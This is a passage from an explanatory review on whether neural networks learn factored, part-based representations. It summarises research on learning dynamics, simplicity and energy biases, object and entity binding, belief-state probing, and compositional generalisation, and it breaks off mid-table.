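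Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images. Each network compressed an image into ten numbers and reconstructed it, with an added penalty meant to separate the factors. The random starting weights and the settings affected the separation more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good networks without labels for the true factors. So even training networks to find independent components did not reliably produce the intended parts. Shai and colleagues' transformers separated the five processes without such a penalty, so something else must have favoured the separation.

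### Networks learn strong patterns first

The best understood candidate is the way deep linear networks learn, which involves no preference for parts. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out how this learning proceeds in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by another. A single matrix could compute the same function but would learn it differently.

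The network receives an item, such as a canary, and must output its properties. Saxe and colleagues divide the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength s that measures how much of the data it accounts for. If the initial weights are small and the items are uncorrelated, the network learns each pattern independently of the others.

For a single pattern, the two layers behave like two numbers, w₁ and w₂. Their product, a, is the amount of the pattern that the network has learned so far. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

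τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)  and  τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

Here τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the equations combine into one:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first, because a small a makes the right-hand side small. Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

To find when the pattern reaches half its final size, we set a = s/2. This gives e^(2st/τ) = s/a₀ − 1, and therefore

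t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned after about 1.04τ and a pattern of strength 1 after about 3.45τ. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final size. In a network with only one layer of weights, both would be half learned at about 0.69τ. Depth causes the delay between them because each layer's progress depends on the other's.

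The network therefore learns broad distinctions before fine ones. A version of Saxe and colleagues' example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals.

| Pattern | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15τ |
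| Canary against salmon, or oak against rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

Once the network has learned the first two patterns but not the third, it doesn't distinguish the canary from the salmon and outputs 1/2 for "can fly" for both. So for a while, its answer about the salmon is worse than it was earlier. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to the false beliefs that children sometimes hold, such as that worms have bones.

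We can apply the same formula to parts and the interactions between them. Suppose the items are a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Four properties depend only on colour and four only on shape, and each is +1 or −1. A ninth property depends on the combination of colour and shape. It is +0.5 for the red square and the blue circle, and −0.5 for the other two. The strengths are then 4 for colour, 4 for shape and 1 for the combination. The network has half learned colour and shape by 1.04τ, but it takes until 3.45τ to half learn the combination.

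In the middle layer, the four items would first spread out into a flat square, with colour along one direction and shape along a perpendicular one. Later, learning the combination would move two opposite corners above the plane and the other two below it. The representation would be factored at first and then increase in dimension, much like those in networks trained on noisy tokens, which fall to ten dimensions early and expand later. The network learns the parts first here only because they are the stronger patterns. If more of the properties depended on the combination, it would learn the combination first.

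The formula assumes a linear network, very small initial weights, squared error and plain gradient descent. A transformer trained with Adam meets few of these conditions, although Saxe and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which a nonlinear network also learned broad distinctions before fine ones. Learning speed can explain why a network is factored for a time, but not why it would stay factored when that makes it less accurate, since a deep linear network eventually learns every pattern.

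### A preference for simple functions

Another possibility is that networks favour functions that are simple in some sense, and that dividing the world into parts makes the required function simpler. An informal post on the forum LessWrong, *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions*, argues for a version of this by counting weight settings. A network with several layers computes one function after another, and there may be many ways to break a given function into such steps. Each way adds to the number of weight settings that implement the function. If we chose weights uniformly at random, we would be more likely to get a function with many decompositions than one with few.

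To see how the count works in a small case, suppose each of two layers can copy a single bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. That makes 16 settings. Two of them copy the bit overall, by copying twice or flipping twice, and another two flip it. The other 12 give the same output whatever the input, with six always giving 0 and six always giving 1. A setting chosen at random is therefore three times as likely to always output 0 as to copy the bit.

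The count in this case favours the most trivial functions, and it concerns steps that follow one another, not parts that exist side by side. Also, when parts are independent, the factored and joint forms give identical predictions. They therefore implement the same function, and counting the weight settings that produce that function can't favour either form. We would have to count the weight settings behind each representation separately, which the post doesn't do. It also offers no experiment, and training by gradient descent is not the same as choosing weights uniformly.

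In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) give a more precise argument. They encode everything in variables that are either +1 or −1. Any function of such variables is a weighted sum of products of them, and the function's degree is the largest number of variables in any one product. If z₁ and z₂ are the faces of two coins, the second coin's face is z₂, which has degree 1, and whether the coins match is z₁z₂, which has degree 2.

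A network can solve a task directly from its input, or it can first compute a representation and solve the task from that. Zhang and colleagues add up the degrees of the steps in each route and assume that the learner takes the route with the lowest total. For a single task, the direct route never has a higher total. With many tasks, using a shared representation gives a lower total if it makes enough of them simpler.

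We can compare the pair (z₁, z₂) with the pair (z₁, m), where m = z₁z₂ indicates whether the coins match, to see which representation is favored. Both pairs contain the same information.

| Task | Degree from (z₁, z₂) | Degree from (z₁, m) |
|---|---|---|
| Report the second coin | 1 | 2, because z₂ = z₁m |
| Report whether the coins match | 2 | 1 |

Neither pair is better for both tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that if tasks are drawn uniformly from all possible functions of the hidden variables, every representation that keeps the necessary information is equally good on average in the limit of many tasks. But if tasks with a low degree in the hidden variables get even slightly more weight, the best representation as the number of tasks grows is the hidden variables themselves, possibly reordered or with their signs flipped.

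This avoids the impossibility theorem by adding two assumptions, one about the learner and one about the world. The result depends heavily on the assumption about the world, which makes the true variables the ones in which tasks tend to be simple. If most useful questions were about whether the coins match, the match would be a better candidate for a part. Zhang and colleagues also need some tasks of degree 1, in which hidden variables appear directly in the answer, though they conjecture that many settings don't require this.

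The result also depends on the network's architecture. A function that can be written as a short product may be hard to build from a network's operations. Zhang and colleagues prove that the true variables are still favored if the network's operations preserve the degrees of functions, and that otherwise a scrambled version can be favored instead. To illustrate this, they trained ordinary networks to fit polynomials. These networks used the ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, and extrapolated poorly beyond the range of the training data. Replacing half of the ReLUs with operations that square a number or leave it unchanged improved the extrapolation considerably.

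The same replacement reduced a transformer's errors in predicting the motion of objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, even though both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly. So architecture can affect which of two equally good fits a network learns. But these two experiments measured only predictions, so they don't show whether the better networks represented the hidden variables separately.

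### What the task demands

Zhang and colleagues' theorem relies on many tasks that share the same hidden variables. *Parallel Decision-Making yields Disentangled World Models* highlights work on a similar setup, in which networks make several decisions at once by accumulating noisy evidence for each. According to the paper, theory and experiments agree that such networks learn to isolate the hidden variables, in what it calls abstract, or disentangled, representations. This happens across architectures, though transformers are particularly well suited to it, and noise in the evidence helps.

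Noise may matter for a geometric reason. Suppose a network must judge which side of several lines a hidden point is on. With perfect evidence, it only needs to store a yes or a no for each line. But if the evidence is noisy, its confidence should depend on how far the point is from each line. The distances from two crossing lines determine the point's position, so a network that reports its confidence correctly must encode that position. This reasoning doesn't single out the horizontal and vertical axes as the true factors, because any other pair of axes would describe the same position, as in Locatello and colleagues' proof.

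How far ahead a network must predict can matter too. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) gave networks a position on a line and a move of up to A steps in either direction, and the networks had to output the new position. Each position and move had its own unrelated input, so the inputs didn't show which positions were neighbours.

The networks could solve the task whether A was large or small, but the activity of the last hidden layer arranged the positions in order along a curve only when A was large. The value of A at which this order appeared grew in proportion to the number of positions.

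Ratzon and Barak's explanation starts from a bias of deep linear networks toward matrices that use few directions. Building on earlier theory, they argue that training moves such a network toward a solution that classifies every example with a set margin and keeps this cost low:

cost = (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)^(L/2)

Here L is the number of layers, and each σ is the strength of one direction in the network's overall matrix. With one layer, a matrix with two directions of strength 1 has the same penalty, 1.41, as a matrix with one direction of strength √2. The first matrix's penalty rises to 2 with two layers and 32 with ten, while the second's stays at 1.41. Adding layers therefore greatly increases the penalty for spreading strength over several directions.

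A longer horizon makes one direction more useful, the one that adds the position and the move. Ratzon and Barak could not prove this for positions on a line, but they derived an estimate for positions on a ring. By their formula, the best linear fit for 100 positions effectively uses about 32 directions when A is 1 and fewer than two when A is 25. They found similar effects of the horizon in nonlinear networks, including one that learned to connect four separate rooms into a single map.

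This is evidence for a bias toward few directions, which isn't the same as a bias toward parts. When Ratzon and Barak trained a network on two separate environments with unrelated inputs, the long horizon led it to represent both along the same directions. Sharing lets the network use fewer directions when it processes one environment at a time. But two parts that vary independently at the same time can't share a direction without losing information, so a bias toward few directions should still give them separate directions. The result would be a factored form, because that is the accurate form with the fewest directions.

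### The cost of activity

A neuron uses energy to fire, and it can't fire at a negative rate. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, in a simple linear model, these two constraints make each neuron respond to at most one of several independent factors.

Suppose two neurons encode two independent factors, each uniform between −1 and 1. If each neuron encodes one factor, it needs a constant of 1 added to its activity to avoid negative values. Alternatively, one neuron could encode 0.8 times the first factor minus 0.6 times the second, and the other could encode 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. This rotation keeps all the information and the total variance, but each mixture can fall as low as −1.4, so it needs a constant of 1.4.

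Energy here means the average squared activity, which is the variance plus the square of the constant.

| | Variance per neuron | Constant squared | Energy of both neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per neuron | 1/3 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Mixed neurons | 1/3 | 1.96 | 4.59 |

The energy cost removes the ambiguity that rotation created in Locatello and colleagues' proof. Whittington and colleagues tested the idea in small linear networks that received a mixture of six independent factors. The networks separated the factors only when all the constraints applied. A penalty that favoured sparse activity did not have the same effect. In deeper networks with nonlinear data, only the later layers separated the factors.

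A second theorem covers networks that receive the factors already mixed. Whittington and colleagues later corrected it because the published statement left out required conditions, including that the activity is a linear function of the factors.

The factors need not be independent, however. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed that whether neurons separate the factors depends mainly on which extreme values occur together. Suppose a mixed neuron adds two uncorrelated factors whose lowest values are both −1. If both factors can be at their lowest together, the neuron needs a constant of 2, whose square is 4. Two separate neurons would each need a constant of 1, and their squares add up to only 2. But if the low values never coincide and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a constant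 of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, less than the total for two separate neurons.

Dorrell and colleagues derived the exact condition for their linear model. It depends on the outer edges of the data and on the correlations between pairs of factors, and removing a single data point can change which solution is best. In one experiment, nonlinear networks received an image with one lit pixel and had to report which region contained the pixel and its place within that region. When the researchers removed extreme combinations of region and place, neurons began to mix the two. The neurons mixed them less when region and place were equally dependent but all the extreme combinations remained. Without the constraints on activity and weights, the networks did not separate region and place even when the two were independent.

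This could make a network look biased toward parts even when the parts are correlated. Because the factory has busy and quiet days, its two machines tend to be on together, but all four combinations of on and off occur. Dorrell and colleagues' condition then favours a separate neuron for each machine's state. The reason for this is unrelated to how well the network predicts. Their model also encodes values it already has, whereas a language model must infer hidden states.

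The energy account explains why parts would line up with single neurons, but a representation can be factored without that alignment. In the mixed version in the table, the two factors still lie in perpendicular directions of activity, so the representation is factored even though no neuron is devoted to one factor. The account doesn't explain why a network would track separate beliefs instead of a joint one.

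### Changing goals

Separate parts might also help when the task keeps changing, an idea Kashtan and Alon (2005) explored in networks produced by simulated evolution. Suppose the goal alternates between detecting that both machines clicked and detecting that at least one did. A network that works out separately whether each machine clicked has to change only its last step when the goal changes, whereas one that computes the answer without separating the machines may have to change everything. The advantage would disappear if each new goal required different parts.

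This mechanism would lead us to expect separate circuits, not just separate directions of activity.

### What could have acted in the small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained each network on a single generator that never changed, so changing goals can't explain their results. The version of the energy account given by Whittington, Dorrell and their colleagues can't explain them either, because the training didn't penalize large activity or large weights, and the residual stream can take negative values.

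Learning speed probably did contribute. A transformer's layers multiply one another's effects, much like the two layers of a deep linear network, and the separate beliefs were by far the strongest patterns in the data. When the parts were independent, once a network had learned the separate beliefs, it had no remaining error that would make it learn their products. That would explain why even a wide network stayed near ten dimensions.

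The form of the task may also have encouraged a bias toward parts, because scoring 432 possible tokens is a little like solving 432 tasks at once. With independent processes, each score is a sum of one term per process, which resembles the low-degree tasks in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. The resemblance is loose because beliefs aren't two-valued variables and the theorem requires the number of tasks to grow without limit. Noise makes the scores depart from these sums, so if this explanation is right, the bias toward parts should weaken as noise increases.

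A long prediction horizon is a less likely cause, because the training objective was to predict only the next token. Training still rewards some information about later tokens, since a transformer's activity at one position also affects its predictions at later positions. The theory behind Ratzon and Barak's account also assumes that a linear rule can classify every training example correctly, which is impossible when the next token is partly random. A bias toward few directions could still arise another way.

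Recurrent networks factored less sharply on the same data. This fits Zhang and colleagues' result that architecture affects which representation needs the fewest resources, but a difference in learning speeds could also explain it. Experimenters could test the possible sources of bias that were absent here by adding weight decay and non-negative activity one at a time, or by training a network on a series of generators that share some of their processes. If factoring then became sharper or lasted longer on noisy data, that would show that these sources can at least strengthen a bias toward parts.

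## Do models trained on natural images and text represent them in parts?

Models trained on natural images and text encode some of the parts people would name, such as which patches of a photograph show the same object. There is much less evidence that they keep different parts in separate directions of activity. In one simple setting, networks trained by gradient descent were far less orderly inside than networks that draw the same picture but were found by a different kind of search.

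Nobody has a list of the true parts of a photograph or web page, so researchers have to propose a part and then look for three kinds of evidence.

- **Readability:** a simple probe recovers the part more accurately than it could from cheaper cues.
- **Separation:** the directions that encode the part don't also encode other parts.
- **Effect:** editing those directions changes the model's output as if only that part had changed.

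Being able to read a part with a probe is, on its own, weak evidence that a model represents that part separately, because a probe can also read a part from a joint representation. An edit can have the expected effect and still change several parts at once. A researcher who proposes enough parts will also find some that fit by luck, so it helps to run the same tests on arbitrarily chosen parts for comparison.

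### Which patches show the same object

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether one can tell from the activity for two patches if they belong to the same object. Their main images had 1,369 patches each.

A linear probe is badly suited to testing whether two image patches belong to the same object. Suppose a network's activity along some direction is +1 for patches of a mug and −1 for patches of a plate. Adding the values for two patches gives 2 or −2 if they match and 0 if they don't, so no single cutoff separates the two cases. Multiplying them gives +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which multiplies projections of the two patches' activity.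 In the network they studied most closely, it beat the linear probe from the middle layers onward. It also beat a probe that first assigned each patch to an object and then compared the assignments.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table compares four networks with that baseline.

| Network | Training task | Best accuracy | Gain over baseline |
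|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching outputs for altered views of one image | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
| CLIP | Match images to their captions | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

All four are large vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the signal. MAE's task is the closest to next-token prediction, because the network predicts missing data from the rest. Its weak result is some evidence against the idea that learning to predict is enough to make a network represent objects. But filling in a patch may depend mostly on nearby texture, and MAE could also encode objects in a form that this probe can't detect.

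Li and colleagues then tested whether DINOv2 uses the signal. They used the probe to find the component of each patch's activity that carries the signal, and shuffled that component among the patches of an image. The overlap between predicted and true objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the loss on the network's own training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average component for its object, the overlap rose to 37.0%. These effects are consistent with DINOv2 using the signal, but the published results don't show how much damage shuffling another component of the same size would do. Li and colleagues also say they haven't established that object binding causes better performance.

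The headline accuracy also hides a weakness. Two patches drawn at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, compared pairs at different distances within objects of similar size. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the probability of a "same object" answer for patches that did belong together followed this curve:

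P(same) = a × e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance in patches. On one set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The probe recognised 97.5% of the matching pairs in small objects, but 61.6% in the largest.

The signal that remains at long range seems to depend on the kind of object. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two of different classes. For a simple measure of similarity between patches, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. In an image containing identical red cars, Li and colleagues similarly found that the middle layers distinguished the cars, but later layers increasingly grouped them together. So the probe partly detects whether patches are near each other and partly whether they show the same kind of thing. Singal leaves the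 cause of the decay open, and notes that some decay is expected because nearby patches have similar activity anyway.

The probe also grouped a part, such as a handle, with its mug as readily as it grouped two patches of the mug. This is weak evidence about whether the network separates handles from mugs, because the probe was trained on labels for whole objects.

Even a perfect object signal would differ from a factored representation of the two machines behind the wall. The beliefs about the machines share one vector, so they need separate directions within it. Objects in an image mostly occupy different patches, so they already have separate vectors. Li and colleagues found that copies of the same car had different values within a shared, low-dimensional subspace. This separates "which object" from "what it looks like" only if the probe splits the activity cleanly, which they assume. Even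 then, the objects share the subspace and don't each have their own directions.

Some networks are designed to represent objects separately. In Slot Attention, a small set of vectors called slots compete for the features of an image, so each slot comes to describe one object. Li and colleagues suggest that better training objectives could strengthen the signal in ordinary transformers and make slots unnecessary. They didn't test a network with slots alongside the others, so their results can't show how much an ordinary transformer loses without slots.

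### Which drink belongs to which person

A language model faces a similar problem when a text says what each of several people likes. As Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out, a list of features doesn't record which ones go together. In *How do language models bind entities in context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models solve this by adding a label to the activity for both a person and what that person likes. According to Li and colleagues, this label occupies a low-dimensional subspace, and editing it can make the model assign one person's attribute to another.

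That picture comes from experiments with short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) points out that Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three groups of items. Later researchers concluded that models find the answer by position, for example by looking up the second pair in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* tests this explanation against two alternatives by copying a model's internal activity from one prompt into its processing of another.

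In their running example, the first prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but replaced its activity at the last token with that from the second prompt. The model's answer then depends on what the copied activity encodes.

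| What the copied activity encodes | Answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | Jam |
| The word in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

With 20 groups in the prompt, the model relied almost entirely on position to answer questions about the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from groups near the right one. The model relied more on the other two methods for these middle groups. It mostly used the word in the question when the answer came last in its group, and the pointer when the answer came first.

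A pointer makes sense because a transformer's attention can only look backward. In "Tim loves tea", the activity at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model first uses "tea" to retrieve a pointer to "Tim" and then follows it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that this was a pointer and not the answer itself by using a second prompt whose answer, such as "cod", never appears in the first. When they copied the second prompt's activity from just before the retrieval step into the first prompt, the model did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to find. When they copied the activity from one layer later, the model answered "cod".

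A formula combining the three methods predicted a model's answer probabilities with a score of 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the predicted and actual distributions are identical. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 scored by giving every group the same probability. The same three methods appeared in nine models from three families, with between 2 billion and 72 billion weights. Adding long stretches of filler text between the groups made the position signal blurrier for early groups and weakened the word-based method.

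These experiments provide strong evidence that the copied activity affects the model's answer, which changed in ways the researchers specified in advance. They provide little evidence that the three signals are separate, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the last token, so the signals could share directions. The results also suggest that binding involves more than a single label for each pair. The word "Ann" itself partly links Ann to her ale, and so does a position signal that spills over onto neighbouring pairs.

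### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Unlike binding, which concerns facts the text states outright, belief states concern hidden facts that a network has to infer. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested for belief states by adding a hidden variable with known behaviour to otherwise ordinary text.

An existing language model, Gemma-2-2B, served as the teacher and generated the text. Jerpelea steered it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. He picked eight unrelated directions, arranged them in a ring, and pushed the teacher's activity along one of them at every token. The direction stayed the same for the next token with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on the ring, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens. This produced 400,000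 documents of 256 tokens each that read roughly like normal text.

Jerpelea knew the ring and could run the teacher under all eight directions, so he could calculate the correct belief after every token. The update rule is the same one we used for the machines, except that the probability of a token depends on all the preceding text.

Each token provides about 0.1 bits of evidence about the active direction, so even this ideal observer identified it correctly only 76.2% of the time.

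He then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the documents alone, without giving it access to the teacher's activity. At the best layer, a linear probe explained 49% of the variance in the correct beliefs. The state with the highest probe reading was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

Two control networks help show what the probe was detecting. The first was trained on text from the unsteered teacher. A probe fitted to it explained little of the variance but still identified the state more often than chance, because the eight directions are ordinary features of language that also occur in unsteered text. The second was trained on text steered with the same eight directions, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven states. On the ring documents, its probe explained 41% of the variance and identified the state with 52% accuracy.

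So most of the probe's success requires only a network that has learned to recognise the eight directions. The extra eight points of variance are the evidence that the main network also learned how the states follow one another. In support of this, the two networks performed equally well on the tokens before a document's first switch, where knowledge of the ring can't help.

Jerpelea also tested whether the network arranges the states themselves in a ring, separately from whether it tracks beliefs about them. He averaged the activity for each state, and the eight averages initially formed a ring in the right order. But just after a switch, the activity may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and that alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When he used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the top two principal components.

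He then looked for a circle in any plane and found one that accounted for 38% of the variance among the eight points. Eight points can go around a circle in 2,520 different orders, and the true order fitted better than any other. For both controls, the true order fell in the middle of the ranking. The ranking is stronger evidence of a ring than the 38%. Eight points vary in seven dimensions and a circle uses two of them, so the orders must account for 2/7 of the variance on average, or about 29%. The ring is probably real, but it is a small part of how the network arranges these states.

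Jerpelea's experiment is the closest anyone has come to repeating the belief-state experiments on realistic text, and it shows that the network tracks the planted variable. Because he planted only one variable, the experiment can't show whether the network keeps its belief about that variable separate from everything else it tracks in the text. He proposes planting several variables at once, which would allow that test. He also didn't edit the network's activity, so we don't know whether its predictions depend on the directions that the probe found.

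### Searching a language model for belief states

Another approach is to look for belief states in an existing model without deciding beforehand what they are about. Levinson (2026) did this for one layer of Gemma-2-9B in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, so he looked for groups of autoencoder directions whose combined activity fills a triangle, or the equivalent shape with more corners.

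He sorted 16,384 directions into groups that span similar subspaces and fitted a shape to each group. Thirteen groups met his criteria. When he grouped directions at random for comparison, only three groups did.

Three directions that each respond to a different kind of context can produce a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture of the three. In that case, the best single direction should predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. Levinson compared these two predictors for 50 tokens, separately for points near the corners and for points in the interior, where a real mixture should matter most.

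| | Groups found in the model | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 13 | 3 |
| Position predicts better near the corners | 3 | 0 |
| Position predicts better in the interior | 4 | 0 |
| Position predicts better in at least one region | 5 | 0 |

Levinson treats it as his central result that five real groups passed and no random groups did, but three random groups are too few to make this convincing. If passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real, all three random groups would still fail about 29% of the time. The earlier difference in the number of groups, thirteen against three, is more evidence that the model's directions have some structure, but it doesn't show that this structure is a set of beliefs.

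One group also passed a test of whether it affects what the model writes. It contains six directions, and its corners seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. When Levinson pushed the model's activity toward a corner, the continuation matched that corner's description 41.9% of the time, the highest score of any group. The best random group scored 35.8%, so a high score on this test is weak evidence by itself. But this group is the only one with a positive score on this test that also passed the prediction test.

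It is a poor example of a belief over three states, though. It passed the prediction test only near the corners, and position in the interior of the triangle predicted almost nothing. A second language model, used as the judge, couldn't reliably recognise the second-person corner even in text that Levinson hadn't steered. That leaves a contrast between first and third person, which needs only a line. Levinson excluded shapes with two corners from his search because they can't be told apart from an ordinary single direction.

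By contrast, nobody has worked out what the triangle's corners mean for the group with the most consistent results on prediction. Position in that triangle beat the best single direction for all 50 tokens, both near the corners and in the interior. Levinson suggests that the group might mix several overlapping distinctions. His method partially recovered all five processes from a small transformer trained on artificial data like Shai and colleagues', so it can find belief states where they exist. For natural text, he has no true states to compare against, and he calls his findings preliminary.

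Sparse autoencoders also limit what this search can show about parts, because they describe any activity as a sum of separate directions, whether or not the model uses those directions separately. The existence of such a description is therefore no more informative than the fact that every process can be divided into two agents.

### The same picture from very different networks

The most direct challenge to the idea that training leads networks to represent things in parts comes from networks that each draw a single picture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same image of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Since these are the only inputs, a researcher can see everything a neuron does by colouring every pixel according to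 that neuron's activity.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked the most interesting as parents, and the software made the next generation by randomly changing the networks that produced those pictures. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network an equivalent layered architecture and random starting weights, then trained it by gradient descent to copy the finished skull.

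In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing a single weight may open the mouth wider or close one eye. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork that isn't symmetric until the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network computes the same thing several times in unconnected ways, as it does for the two halves of the face. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect one another.

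Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network contained tidy features spread across many neurons, which wouldn't show up in any single one. They looked at the principal components of the activity and changed many weights at once in random directions. They still found disorder in the trained network and meaningful variation in the bred one.

The comparison favours the bred network. People kept choosing pictures whose offspring looked good, so a network whose offspring were mostly ruined would probably have died out. Kumar and colleagues note that searches of this kind favour networks that are easy to modify, which is the property that changing the weights tests. The other network was trained by gradient descent on one finished picture of a skull. A single image doesn't show that the mouth can open while the eyes stay the same, so we shouldn't expect the network to find those parts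 without a strong bias toward them.

The order of learning may matter too. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a face, and later generations built on it. Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary method, given a fixed picture to reproduce, produced larger and more bloated networks than the breeders did. This suggests that the problem comes less from gradient descent than from aiming at one fixed target, which fits the idea that changing goals favour separate parts.

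Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a partial reply in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the sparse wiring of a bred network, reset its other weights and retrained it by gradient descent, after which some symmetric features appeared inside it. They also had some success with densely connected networks by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others and then training the rest further. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number depended on the picture.

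The researchers changed each weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which it did.

| | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing similar neurons, best version | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Bred networks | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Gradient descent can therefore find somewhat more orderly networks, but they are still much less orderly than the bred ones. The score is also only a rough measure of parts, because a weight passes if it has no effect on the picture, or if it changes the mouth and the eyes together and the result still looks like a skull.

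*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replicates Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures in place of people. Changing the weights of the resulting skull network mostly left a recognisable skull, so it was much less fractured than Kumar and colleagues' trained network. But its weights didn't correspond to features such as an eye or a mouth. Perhaps breeding without a fixed target is enough to make a network robust, while a neat division into parts depends on human choices or a longer search. This is a guess, because the comparison includes only one skull from each source. The evidence for neatly factored networks also comes mostly from Picbreeder, which later papers such as *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) also use for their examples.

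It isn't clear how far any of this applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues point to inconsistent behaviour. For example, GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. We would expect these failures if a model had separate procedures for what should be one skill, but they could also come from a single procedure that works less well on unusual inputs. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from behaviour whether the model had unified its procedures or just covered more cases. They also suggest that training on many skulls instead of one might produce a unified representation, but they didn't try it.

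A fractured network can still be factored in the sense used by Shai and colleagues, because Kumar and colleagues are mainly concerned with how weights compute things, whereas a factored representation is a property of activity. In Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes can read the state of each square from the network's activity. But researchers cited by Kumar and colleagues found that the network updates the board with many narrow rules rather than a single general procedure for flipping pieces. One rule applies only when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

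## Do networks with factored representations handle new combinations?

Factored representations can help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts, but the network must also combine the parts by a rule that works for combinations missing from its training data. Whether it learns such a rule depends on the task, the layers after the representation and which combinations it was trained on.

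Compositional generalisation means behaving correctly on new combinations of familiar parts. The experiments with small transformers provide little evidence about it. Shai and colleagues trained their networks on all 432 combinations of symbols, so their results show that a network can represent parts separately, but not that it can use them in combinations absent from its training.

### The missing blue circle

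Suppose we train a network to output −1 for a square and +1 for a circle, using red squares, blue squares and red circles. We then test it on blue circles. Its representation has four features (square, circle, red and blue), each equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise.

An additive readout gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present. Red and blue squares need the same output, so red and blue must have the same weight. A blue circle therefore gets the same output as a red circle, which is correct.

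Now suppose the representation also has one feature for each combination, such as "red circle". Colour and shape still have their own directions, and a linear probe can still read both perfectly. But the readout can now partly memorise the training cases, and many sets of weights fit them. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

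| | Shape | Colour | Combination | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | −13/21 | 1/21 | −9/21 | −1 |
| Blue square | −13/21 | −4/21 | −4/21 | −1 |
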